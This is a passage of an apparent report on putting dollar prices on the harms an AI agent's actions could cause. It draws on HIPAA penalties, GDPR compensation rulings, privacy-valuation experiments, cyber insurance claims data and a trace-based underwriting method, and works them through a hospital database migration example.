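In the US, hospitals are subject to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which has a fixed schedule of penalties for each violation. The amounts below come from *Penalty adjustment and table* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set them in January in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). They will stay in force for longer than usual because in April the White House budget director cancelled this year's inflation increase (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

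| The hospital's fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Violations that reach the yearly cap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 | $73,011 | 15,106 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | 1,500 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | 150 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | 30 |

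The yearly cap for violations of the same provision is $2,190,294 in every tier. HHS may consider the harm to patients when it sets a penalty within a tier, but the tier depends only on fault. The minimum for the worst tier is about 500 times the minimum for the mildest, even if patients are affected in the same way.

The cap also makes the price per record depend on the size of the leak. Suppose HHS counts each exposed record as one violation in the mildest tier. For route A, 40,000 × $145 = $5.8 million, which exceeds the cap, so the penalty is about $55 a record. Route B exposes 120,000 records for the same total penalty, or about $18 a record. Records after the 15,106th add nothing to the penalty, so an agent that used this schedule to price harm would assign no value to stopping a leak past that point.

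The cap can also be much lower. HHS said in a 2019 notice that it would use smaller yearly caps for the three less serious tiers. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* still lists that notice among its references. The cap for the mildest tier was $25,000, or about $36,500 after inflation, which comes to 91 cents a record on route A.

The amount per person falls further in large leaks. In 2018 the health insurer Anthem paid HHS $16 million, or about 20 cents per person, over the theft of data on nearly 79 million people.

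### Compensation for the people affected

Compensation should be a better guide than fines because it is meant to make up for the victim's loss. Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress.

The Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets the GDPR for all member states, has kept compensation separate from punishment. It ruled in December 2023 that a company's degree of fault does not change the amount of compensation, and in April 2024 that national courts may not use the criteria for fines to calculate it. These rulings support the case against using fines as prices for harm, because a fine and the harm to a person are different quantities under EU law.

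The Court has also settled much of what counts as harm. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, which had estimated people's political leanings without their consent, it held that claimants must show some damage beyond the infringement itself to be compensated, though the damage can be slight. Later that year, after hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. In January 2024 it considered an electronics shop that had handed one customer's papers to another and got them back within half an hour. It held that if nobody had read the papers, the risk of misuse was hypothetical and the customer had suffered no damage.

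The Court leaves the amounts to national judges, so there is no standard European amount. The nearest thing to one comes from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled in November 2024 on the same scraping of Facebook profiles that led to Meta's €265 million fine. The scrapers had entered possible phone numbers in bulk into Facebook's feature for finding friends, matched them to profiles and put the results online. The claimant's data included his name, workplace and phone number. The court held that losing control of such data is damage in itself, even if the loss is brief and nobody misuses the data. It sent the case back to a lower court but indicated that about €100 would be reasonable.

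The court also said the amount should depend on how sensitive the data is, how many people could get it, for how long, and whether the person can regain control. One guide is the effort of regaining control, for example by changing a phone number. This suggests €100 is too low for the hospital's patients, because their medicines reveal illnesses, which they can't change as they could a phone number. But limited exposure could justify a lower amount. A misplaced hospital database may be available to a few people for an hour, while scraped profiles on the open internet are available to everybody.

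For the same leak, the regulator's fine was €0.50 per person and the court's figure for compensation was €100, which is 200 times higher. If all 533 million people were entitled to that much, Meta would owe €53.3 billion. It will never pay anything like this, because most people do not sue. But the number of people who sue does not change how much harm the leak did, so an operator that wants to measure harm should multiply the award by the number of people affected.

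Later awards are similar in size. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for allowing his IP address to reach Meta in the US. That month the German court also let stand a €500 award to a customer whom a phone company had wrongly reported to a credit agency, but it gave nothing to a man who had received one unwanted advertising email. In September 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that worry or annoyance can be enough for a claim if the claimant proves it. These cases involve different wrongs, and none is about leaked medical records, so they support little more than an order of magnitude. Judges also chose round sums, such as €100 for lost control, rather than measuring the harm as economists measure a wage difference.

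Some US laws avoid the difficulty of proving harm by setting damages per person. Under California's consumer privacy law, people whose unencrypted data is stolen because a business had poor security can claim between $107 and $799 each. California's medical confidentiality law allows $1,000 per patient for a negligent release of medical information, without proof of loss. At $1,000 per patient, damages for route A would be $40 million.

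Courts have been reluctant to multiply such sums by the number of people affected. A thief stole a computer holding the records of about 4 million patients from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, and the patients sought $1,000 each, or around $4 billion in total. An appeal court dismissed the claim in 2014 because the patients could not show that anybody had looked at the records. Settlements also pay less per person, as when Anthem settled its customers' lawsuits for $115 million, or about $1.46 for each person affected before lawyers' fees.

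The Sutter ruling and the European ruling about the electronics shop both depend on whether anyone read the data, which the hospital's table does not record. This matters for an agent because its typical mistake may be to copy a file to the wrong folder, where it might go unread. A price based on court awards fits records that somebody has probably read or could read for a long time. If a file was exposed for only ten minutes, the operator should multiply that price by the probability that anybody opened it.

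### What people would pay, and what they would demand

The VSL comes from people's own choices about risk, and economists have tried to price privacy in the same way. They distinguish between willingness to pay, the most a person would give to protect her data, and willingness to accept, the least she would take to give it up. Willingness to accept is usually higher, but for data the gap is so large that it is hard to say what the price is.

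*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes a field experiment near Pittsburgh in which researchers offered 349 women at a shopping centre gift cards for filling in a survey. The survey was a decoy used to study the choice between a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to the shopper's name and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to it. Some shoppers first received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, in effect selling their data for $2. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect paying $2 for privacy. Both cards were within reach, so swapping took no effort.

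| How the researchers presented the choice | Share choosing the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the $10 anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Started with the $12 identified card | 9.7% |

About half of the shoppers who already had privacy refused to sell it for $2, while fewer than one in ten of those without it would buy it for $2. Everyone faced the same two final outcomes, so these shares would be about equal if shoppers had a settled value for their privacy. Going by the majority in each group, privacy was worth a little more than $2 to the first and less than $2 to the second. The shoppers were paying attention, as 95.7% of a further group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one. The evidence for an effect from the order of description is weaker,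 because that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found a larger gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. People also demanded significantly more when the researchers reminded them that the data included health information.

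Monthly payments are hard to apply to a leak, which happens once but cannot be undone. Over ten years, $5 a month comes to $600 and $80 a month to $9,600, both far more than the German court's €100. But the respondents were thinking about a company's access to many kinds of data, whereas a leak may involve a single file.

The hospital has a reason to use willingness to accept rather than willingness to pay. The patients already have a right to the privacy of their records, and the agent would be taking it away, so the argument for a higher VSL for imposed risks applies here too. But Acquisti and colleagues report a suggestion by Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, that sellers name a high sum to signal that their dignity is not for sale. Such an answer would show that patients object to the trade, but not how much harm a leak would do them. Winegar and Sunstein conclude that both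 measures are "highly unreliable guides" to people's welfare, and that policymakers should give them little or no weight unless something is done about people's lack of information and their biases.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) helps to explain why the figures are so unstable. It reports that the ratio between the two measures was 5.47 for privacy in one experiment, compared with a typical 2.92 for other goods. Researchers have often blamed temptation, arguing that people want privacy but cannot resist a discount today. Cofone tested this in an online field experiment, reasoning that people who fear temptation should value a way to bind themselves in advance, while people who are unsure about the risk should value the freedom to change their minds later. Participants favoured flexibility, which suggests that they were unsure about the risk. If so, a low price for data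 does not show that leaks do little harm, because the people naming the price do not know what could happen to them. Workers in dangerous jobs have a better idea of their risks, which is one reason to trust the VSL more than any privacy valuation.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with users of personalised AI, fits this explanation. Participants could pay for a label that guaranteed against a leak. They were generally willing to pay the full economic cost of a leak, and those who used personalisation paid even more on average. Earlier studies had found people unwilling to pay for protection, but this label removed the uncertainty, and the consequences of a leak were easy to calculate. The result is encouraging about people's ability to value privacy, but it doesn't give the hospital a price, because the researchers set the cost of a leak themselves. To use the method, the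 hospital would first have to tell patients what a leak would cost them, which is the figure it is trying to find.

People sell ordinary data at low prices. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, asked people whether they would sell their data from the social network X for random offers of $0.25 to $1.75, and 67% were willing. They could refuse and knew who the buyer was, whereas a patient whose records leak cannot refuse, and the records may reach a blackmailer.

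An average price also understates the harm to people who have the most to lose. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) separates a taste for privacy in itself from the money a person expects to lose if a company learns something about her. People value privacy in itself at an average of $0.14 to $2.37 for each piece of demographic information, but the amount varies widely between people. A leaked list of medicines may be a minor embarrassment for most patients, but someone who has hidden an HIV infection from an employer could lose a job. A flat price per record treats both patients alike, so the operator would do better to set a higher price for more sensitive files.

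### Which price to use

Legal maximums can be left out because they limit punishment and do not measure harm. The fines imposed, which were 20 cents to about £15 a person in most of these cases, depend on the company's size, fault and negotiators. Court awards are the best available source because only they are meant to equal the victim's loss. They suggest about €100 for contact details that anyone can find online and several hundred euros for more serious wrongs. The $1,000 in California's medical law is a reasonable upper figure for health data. The experiments and marketplace offers suggest a dollar or two for ordinary data that its owner gives up willingly. Ignoring the difference between dollars and euros, which is trivial here, the sources support a range of about $1 to $1,000 a record.

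The top of that range is 1,000 times the bottom, compared with two and a half times for the VSL. Much of the spread comes from differences in the kind of data and who can read it, so an operator can narrow the range by setting separate prices for, say, email addresses and diagnoses. Some of the spread would remain even for a single kind of data, because nobody has measured the harm well.

The hospital example uses $5 a record to keep the arithmetic simple. No source supports that specific figure. The $5 in Winegar and Sunstein's survey is a monthly payment, and the €5 in the worked case of two companies happens to result from the smaller company's turnover. For the hospital, $5 is probably too low, because the records show which medicines people take.

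At an illustrative price of $5 each, the 40,000 records on route A cost $200,000 if the move fails, the same as the outage and somewhat less than the $284,000 for the deaths. The cost is $40,000 at $1 per record and $40 million at $1,000. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss from exposed records is $2,000 at $5 per record, but it could range from $400 to $400,000. The choice of route may depend on this price, so the hospital should repeat its calculation with a low and a high value, as the Department of Transportation does for deaths.

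## Pricing losses from insurance claims and loss models

The outage cost in the hospital's table is already in dollars, but someone has to estimate it. Insurers routinely estimate such losses and keep records of what outages, leaks and botched changes have cost their customers. These records are the best source for the operator's own losses but a poor source for anyone else's, because an insurer records only what it may have to pay.

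### Frequency, severity and the contract

Insurers calculate expected loss by multiplying claim frequency by claim severity. Frequency is how often claims occur, usually per policy per year. Severity is the size of a claim, which the insurer Chubb reports as an average. A firm with a 5% yearly chance of an outage that costs $400,000 on average has an expected loss of 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 a year.

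The contract then determines how much of a loss the insurer pays. The deductible is the first part of the loss, which the customer bears. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. For a loss S, a deductible D and a limit C:

payment = min(max(S − D, 0), C)

With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $500,000, the insurer pays nothing on a loss of $40,000, $150,000 on a loss of $200,000, and $500,000 on any loss of $550,000 or more. Many policies also have sublimits, which are lower limits for particular costs such as ransom payments.

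An insurer that prices agent failures may also apply an attribution discount, which lowers the expected payment because some customers will be unable to prove that the agent caused their loss. For example, if an agent and an engineer both changed a database on the day it failed, the customer may be unable to tell from the logs which change caused the failure.

### How large the losses are

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the think tank RAND, analysed about 12,000 cyber incidents. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or 0.4% of its yearly revenue, according to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*. Companies lose more to fraud or bad debt.

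In newer studies, the typical loss depends heavily on whose losses the study counts. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses public sources such as company filings and lawsuits, found a median loss of $603,000 for 2015 to 2024. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which uses US insurance claims for incidents from 2019 to 2025, found a median of $83,000. Much of the gap probably comes from small losses, which lead to insurance claims but seldom become public. In Verizon's data, the median is about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million.

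Both studies found losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large ones make up much of the total. In Verizon's data, 10% of losses exceeded $920,000 and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers more than 10,000 claims, which ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million. Companies with revenue of at least $2 billion made 2% of those claims but accounted for 51% of the cost, according to the law firm MLT Aikins.

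When losses have a heavy tail, the average loss is far above the typical one. Suppose 99 firms lose $100,000 each and one loses $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, 11 times what nearly every firm lost. In Cyentia's data, the average is $14 million, 23 times the median. Verizon deliberately leaves the average out of its report.

Expected loss is by definition an average, so an operator can't calculate it from the median loss. Cyentia puts the chance that a typical organisation has an incident in the next year at 9.3%. Multiplying this by the median loss gives about $56,000 a year, while multiplying it by the average loss gives $1.3 million. The second calculation is correct in principle, but a handful of disasters determine its result, so an operator should look at the tail loss as well as the expected loss.

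Loss figures also go out of date. Verizon's median rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about 23%. Among Chubb's US customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The type of incident makes an even larger difference. Cyentia estimates that by 2024 the median loss was $3.2 million for ransomware and $6,900 for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, although one in ten incidents in the second group cost over $1.6 million. An agent that copies a file to the wrong folder has made an accidental disclosure, so the overall median of $603,000 would overstate the typical loss from such a mistake by a factor of almost 90.

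These studies are more useful for estimating severity than frequency. The 9.3% is a yearly figure for a whole organisation, and most of the incidents it is based on are attacks by people. It doesn't show how often an agent will fail when it moves a database, so the hospital would still have to estimate its 1% from tests of the agent.

### Why an average cost per record misleads

A popular shortcut is to multiply the number of exposed records by an average cost per record. Around 2013, the Ponemon Institute put that average at $150. Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, point out that a leak of 10 million records would cost $1.5 billion at that rate. A later model, in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, gives $448 million for the same leak.

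The table uses four of the cases they describe to show how much the cost per record varies.

| Company | Records | Cost | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle (payment cards) | 2,000 | $2.3 million in response costs | $1,150 |
| Equifax (personal data) | 145 million | $353 million in response costs | $2.43 |
| Aetna (health data) | 12,000 | $19 million in settlements | $1,583 |
| Quest Diagnostics (health data) | 34,000 | $195,000 in settlements | $5.74 |

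Aetna and Quest both paid settlements over leaked health data, but Aetna paid about 276 times as much per record. A hospital that used the per-record amount from one case to estimate the settlement in the other could be badly wrong.

Part of the problem is that a company's costs grow more slowly than the number of records. Theriot and Gowan studied 2,983 breaches and found that 10% more records go with about 5% more in initial response costs, 2.5% more in later costs such as lawsuits, and 2% more in fines and judgments. For the initial response this means roughly:

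cost ∝ records^0.51

Route B exposes three times as many records as route A, so the hospital's response would cost 3^0.51 ≈ 1.75 times as much. The cost less than triples because one team of investigators can handle either leak, and only some of the work, such as notifying patients, grows with the number of people.

The number of records also explains little of the remaining variation. According to ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, a model based on cost per record explained 13% of the variation in losses in 2013 and 2% in 2014. The average cost per record is unreliable even for breaches of ordinary size. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, which would include route A but not route B. The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested the average on incidents within that range and found a 74% chance of an error of at least 100%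 and a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten.

These results are not evidence against the flat $5 a record for harm to patients. If 120,000 patients lose their privacy instead of 40,000, the total harm is about three times as large, because the harm to each patient does not shrink. The operator should price patients' harm per record and estimate its own costs separately, from incidents of a similar kind and size.

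### Scoring each tool call

Breach data describes whole companies, but an operator wants to price what one agent is about to do. Xu and colleagues do this with a method called trace-economic underwriting. Underwriting is how an insurer decides which risks to cover and at what price, and a trace is the log of an agent's tool calls and messages during one job. They price each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same command can be harmless on a test database and ruinous on a bank's.

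Fixed rules first sort every tool call into a class, such as read, write, database, financial or delete. No language model judges the calls, so an auditor can check the rules, although they match words and can mistake a coding job for a financial one. Each call then receives five scores:

- **Irreversibility (α)** is how hard the call is to undo, from 0 to 1.
- **Blast radius (β)** has a narrower meaning here and reflects how many files, records or services the call affects.
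- **Uncertainty (γ)** is how unsure the agent seems, judged for instance by whether it would choose the same call if asked again.
- **Timing (δ)** is the call's position in the job.
- **Attribution (ε)** is how well the logs would prove that the call caused a loss.

The risk score of the call is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. For coding, the weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, in the order they appear in the formula. For financial work, the weight for attribution is 0.50.

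Irreversibility (α) multiplies everything else in the formula, so a call with α = 0 scores zero however many files it touches. The table shows some of the default values, which an operator can change if, for example, it has better backups.

| Tool call | α |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Database insert with rollback | 0.20 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
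| Email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent delete | 1.00 |

Multiplying the sum by irreversibility is better than adding irreversibility as a fifth term. With addition, a search through a million files could score higher than the permanent deletion of one important file.

The α of zero for reading is harder to defend when the harm is loss of privacy. An agent that opens patient files it has no right to see has exposed them, and nobody can undo that. Xu and colleagues mapped 10,037 public security incidents to the kinds of loss in their model, and 93.1% involved exposed private data or secrets. Their method will catch many such leaks when the agent sends the data out, because an external message has an α of 0.80, but it gives no weight to the unauthorised reading itself.

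One of their examples is close to the hospital's problem. An agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then migrates a live database, using ten tool calls in all. Most are reads or checks that score zero, and an edit to the program scores 0.081. The migration overwrites live records without a dry run, and its score is

r = 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62

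If the database had a rollback that lowered α to 0.20, the same migration would score only 0.14.

### From a score to a claimable loss

The next step combines the scores from one job into a session risk R, which is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the average among the worst calls. The second part is needed because one dangerous deletion barely raises the overall average when the agent also makes many harmless reads. In the example, the average is 0.070 and the worst call scores 0.621, so R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.29.

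A formula, p = σ(6R − 3), then converts R into a probability of loss, which is 22% here. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice as much, because it includes a charge for tail loss. With the rollback, the probability of loss would fall to about 7%.

The result is sensitive to how many calls count as the worst. The example counts only the migration, but the paper's general setting is the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten calls. The probability would then be about 13%, below the example's 15% threshold for stopping the agent, so the migration would go ahead. The numbers 6 and −3 are also defaults that an insurer would have to adjust using real failures.

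The last step applies the contract. The expected claimable loss is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v is the attribution discount, calculated as the average attribution score of the calls, and ρ is the share of the loss that the user retains after the deductible and limit. E is the average over possible sizes of the loss S.

Suppose the hospital insures against the outage on route C, which has a 1% chance of happening and would cost exactly $700,000. The deductible is $50,000, the limit is $500,000, the hospital retains 10% and the attribution discount is 0.8. The deductible reduces the loss to $650,000, and the limit reduces that to $500,000. The expected claimable loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $3,600, while the full expected loss is 0.01 × $700,000 = $7,000. The next table breaks down the $3,400 difference.

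| Step | Expected loss left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $7,000 | |
| After the deductible | $6,500 | $500 |
| After the limit | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| After the hospital's 10% share | $4,500 | $500 |
| After the attribution discount | $3,600 | $900 |

The first three steps leave part of the cost with the hospital, and the fourth accounts for claims that fail for lack of proof, but none of them reduces the harm caused by the outage.

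An operator that wants to measure blast radius can keep the first part of the method and drop the contract terms, leaving p × E[S]. It should also reconsider the attribution score in r. Insurers have reason to care about proof, but in a measure of harm the score makes poorly logged actions look safer than well-logged ones.

### How good is the evidence for the method?

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 jobs for four types of customer and compared prices with the correct expected loss. A single price for all users of the same product was off by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces were off by $569.

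That is a large improvement, but the simulator made it easy to achieve. The simulator drew a true probability of failure for each job and then generated most of the action scores from that probability, with some random noise, so the method had to recover a number already built into its inputs. On 5,000 real coding runs, the method ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of logs. The method therefore gives up little accuracy in return for rules that people can check, but neither it nor the neural network predicts failure well.

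The second result is an audit of 300 labels, in which experts left 295 unchanged. They were checking labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. Only 53.7% of the reasons given for the size of the loss received a full "yes", and the rest received a "partial". The paper says the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

The third result is that choosing jobs for review by their expected loss cut the tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100, in the 1,000 recorded coding tasks mentioned earlier. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the agent made a delete, database or financial call, left a tail loss of about $5,000 even though it intervened more often. Charging accurate premiums without any review did not reduce the tail loss, because premiums only change who pays for a loss.

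The method itself sets both the dollar amounts in this test and the share of each loss that a review prevents, so the 72% is partly an assumption. The comparison between the two rules is more credible because both use the same assumptions.

Data can replace these assumptions only after insurers have settled enough claims for losses caused by AI agents. Xu and colleagues check their amounts against 31 public losses, which range from $812, for an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about fares, to $2.3 billion, for a cyberattack on the payment firm Change Healthcare. Such a list can show that a loss of a certain size is possible, but not how often an agent will cause one.

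The method also applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. An insurer can compare one database migration with a thousand others, but it has no comparable history for a general-purpose agent that does something new every day.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Many companies hold insurance policies written before AI agents were common. In July, Rosanes (2026) warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over such policies may already be forming. Reuters reported in August that it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. A policy that covers only attacks may pay when a criminal deletes a database but not when the company's own agent does.

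Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In August, Jergler (2026) described them as preparing to do so in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and policies for professional mistakes. Most customers had not checked whether they were affected.

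In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has an interest in saying this because she founded a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, but the other reports point the same way. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal disputes over the new exclusions. These seem likely, since AI now drafts marketing material and screens job applicants, and it will often be unclear whether AI caused a loss.

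A claimable loss may have little to do with harm. If the hospital's policy excluded AI, the claimable loss on route C would fall from $3,600 to zero, but the outage would still cost $700,000.

Other companies want to fill the gap in coverage. Besides Cowbell's policy for small firms, a San Francisco startup called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a blueprint for insuring agents. Its authors include Romanosky and staff of the insurer QBE.

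Insurers have good reason to be careful because many of their customers use the same models. Suppose agent failures cost an insurer $2,000 per customer in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update causes losses of $200,000 for every customer. Signing up more customers does not spread this risk, because they would all claim in the same year. An insurer that holds $10,000 per customer could not cover those claims, whether it has ten customers or ten thousand.

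Charging for tail loss can make insurance too expensive to be worth buying. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a full charge for tail loss covered the claims in 79.8% of portfolios, while premiums from a rival formula did so in at most 4.5%. But with the full charge, insurance was worth buying for only 51.5% of the simulated jobs, or 67.5% if the operator also used reviews and other controls. Without a charge for tail loss, it was worth buying for all of them. An operator may therefore find no affordable cover for an agent even if its average loss is small.

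### Harm that nobody claims

Verizon calls insured losses "a potential floor—not a ceiling". It adds the deductible back to each claim, but it cannot count reputational damage, uninsured costs or losses above a coverage limit. It also omits claims on which the insurer paid nothing, because it knows only that those losses were below the deductible.

The most serious omission for measuring blast radius is harm to people who never claim. Only 6.4% of the claims in Verizon's data include a loss from liability to others, such as a lawsuit, and the median such loss is about $22,000. The true share is probably higher because lawsuits take years, but it would still leave out victims who don't know that they could sue. For example, if a patient dies after missing a reminder, the family may never learn that the hospital's database was down.

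The same gap affects the finding that a typical incident costs a company 0.4% of its revenue. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), Romanosky counted costs such as investigations, customer notices, credit monitoring and legal action, all of which fall on the company. If these costs are small, it can be cheaper for a company to accept breaches than to prevent them, as Schneier observes, but that doesn't mean the breaches do little harm. Every time it acted, an agent that minimised only its operator's insured losses would treat a low cost to the operator as little harm.

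The hospital can still use claims data to check its own costs. Verizon found a median business interruption loss of about $90,000, with 2.5% of such losses reaching almost $5 million. The outage costs on all three routes, from $100,000 to $700,000, fall between those figures, so they are plausible. The hospital's table leaves out the cost of responding to an incident, but the median was about $25,000, only an eighth of the outage cost on route A.

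The hospital should exclude payments to patients from its own costs if the VSL and the price per record already cover the harm to those patients. Otherwise it would count the same injury twice, once as harm to the patient and again as the insurer's payment.

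## Adding the prices up and setting a cap

Every row of the hospital's table now has a price, so the operator can add up the prices. The addition is quick, but it takes longer to decide what belongs in the total and then to find out how much the total depends on a price nobody is sure of.

### What belongs in the total

Before pricing anything, the operator has to decide whose losses count. Blast radius covers everything an action affects, so the total should include the patients' losses as well as the hospital's. The hospital may also want to know how much a failure would cost it, but that is a separate total, which includes fines and lawsuits and leaves out harm it doesn't have to pay for.

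A comparison of costs and benefits has to use the same scope for both. In training slides from February, the US Department of Transportation (2026) warns grant applicants not to claim the benefits of an entire project while counting only part of its costs. A hospital would make the same mistake if it credited the agent with the savings from the whole move but ignored the harm to a pharmacy that uses the same database.

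Next, the operator chooses a currency and a base year. An analyst who combined the US Department of Transportation's VSL for 2012 with outage costs in 2025 dollars would price the deaths on route A at $182,000 instead of $284,000. If some losses would come years later, the operator also needs a discount rate, which converts a future sum into its value today. At the 7% in the February slides, a $100,000 loss in ten years counts as about $51,000. The hospital's example leaves out discounting because most of its losses would come soon after the failure.

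The operator then removes anything it has counted twice, such as compensation for harm to patients that the total already includes. It also leaves out fines, which only move money from the hospital to the government. (Lawyers' fees are a real loss and do belong in the total.)

### The hospital's totals

The rest is multiplication and addition:

loss if the action fails = sum of (quantity × price) over all harms

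Multiplying this by the probability of failure gives the expected loss.

The table uses $14.2 million a death and $5 a record.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $284,000 | $71,000 | $56,800 |
| Exposed records | $200,000 | $600,000 | $25,000 |
| Outage | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Total if the move fails | $684,000 | $771,000 | $781,800 |
| Expected loss (1% chance of failure) | $6,840 | $7,710 | $7,818 |

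Suppose the hospital forbids any action that would cost more than $1 million on average if it failed. All three routes are within this cap, and the agent chooses A because it has the lowest total.

Route A has the lowest total cost even though it has the most expected deaths. Compared with Route B, it adds 0.015 expected deaths, priced at $213,000, and its outage costs $100,000 more. But it exposes 80,000 fewer records, which saves $400,000, so its total is $87,000 lower.

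Double counting would have changed this result. If the hospital had added the mildest HIPAA penalty for each record, up to the yearly limit, the totals would have been about $2.87 million for A, $2.96 million for B and $1.51 million for C. The agent would then have preferred C, and all three routes would have exceeded the $1 million cap, although no patient would have been worse off.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of AI systems, uses a more general formula that multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. It also sets a total budget, which is the sum of separate allowances for risk from data, hardware and models. The test compares only the total risk with the total budget, so a model can exceed its allowance if the hardware stays far enough below its own. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that someone still has to calibrate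 the measure of harm and the budgets for each field.

### How far to trust the ranking

The sources on exposed data support anything from about $1 to $1,000 a record, so the hospital should repeat the sum at other prices.

| Price per record | Route A | Route B | Route C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $524,000 | $291,000 | $761,800 | B |
| $5 | $684,000 | $771,000 | $781,800 | A |
| $10 | $884,000 | $1,371,000 | $806,800 | C |
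| $1,000 | $40.5 million | $120.2 million | $5.8 million | C |

Route A is cheapest only if a record is priced between $3.91 and $7.79, a tiny part of the range. Whether a route stays under the cap depends just as much on that price. Route B exceeds the cap at about $7 a record, A at $13 and C at $49.

The VSL matters less here. At $5 a record, A stays cheapest until the VSL reaches $20 million, just above the top of the official range. The ranking is more sensitive to the probability of failure, because B becomes cheaper than A if A's chance of failing is 1.13% instead of 1%. The hospital would need roughly 100,000 trial runs of each route to tell those two probabilities apart reliably.

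Route A has the lowest total in the main calculation, but the $5 price per record is probably too low, and C is the best choice at any price above $7.79. The hospital should therefore not choose A on that total alone. Adding everything into a single total is still useful because it shows that the decision depends mainly on the price of a record, and at what price the best route changes.

Some harms will have no price. In slides from June, the US Department of Transportation (2026) has applicants consider unquantified benefits last, after calculating the rest. The hospital could likewise list harms such as injuries and lost trust next to the total, so that a person reviewing the choice at least sees them.

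### What an average hides

The $684,000 for route A is an average of two outcomes. A failure costs $400,000 if nobody dies and about $14.6 million in the roughly 2% of cases where a patient dies. The $1 million cap applies only to the average, so it allows route A.

A cap on tail loss is harder to pass in this way. To calculate tail loss, the operator chooses a share of cases, for example the worst 1 in 1,000, ranks the outcomes from worst to best, takes outcomes from the top until their probabilities add up to that share, and averages them. On route A, 0.02% of all moves end in a death, ignoring the tiny chance of more than one. The remaining 0.08% of the tail consists of failures without a death:

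tail loss = (0.0002 × $14.6 million + 0.0008 × $400,000) ÷ 0.001 = $3.24 million

Another common measure is value-at-risk, the amount that an action's loss will stay within at a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that a limit on value-at-risk controls how often failures happen but not how severe they are. The table compares the measures at $5 a record.

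| Measure | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $6,840 | $7,710 | $7,818 |
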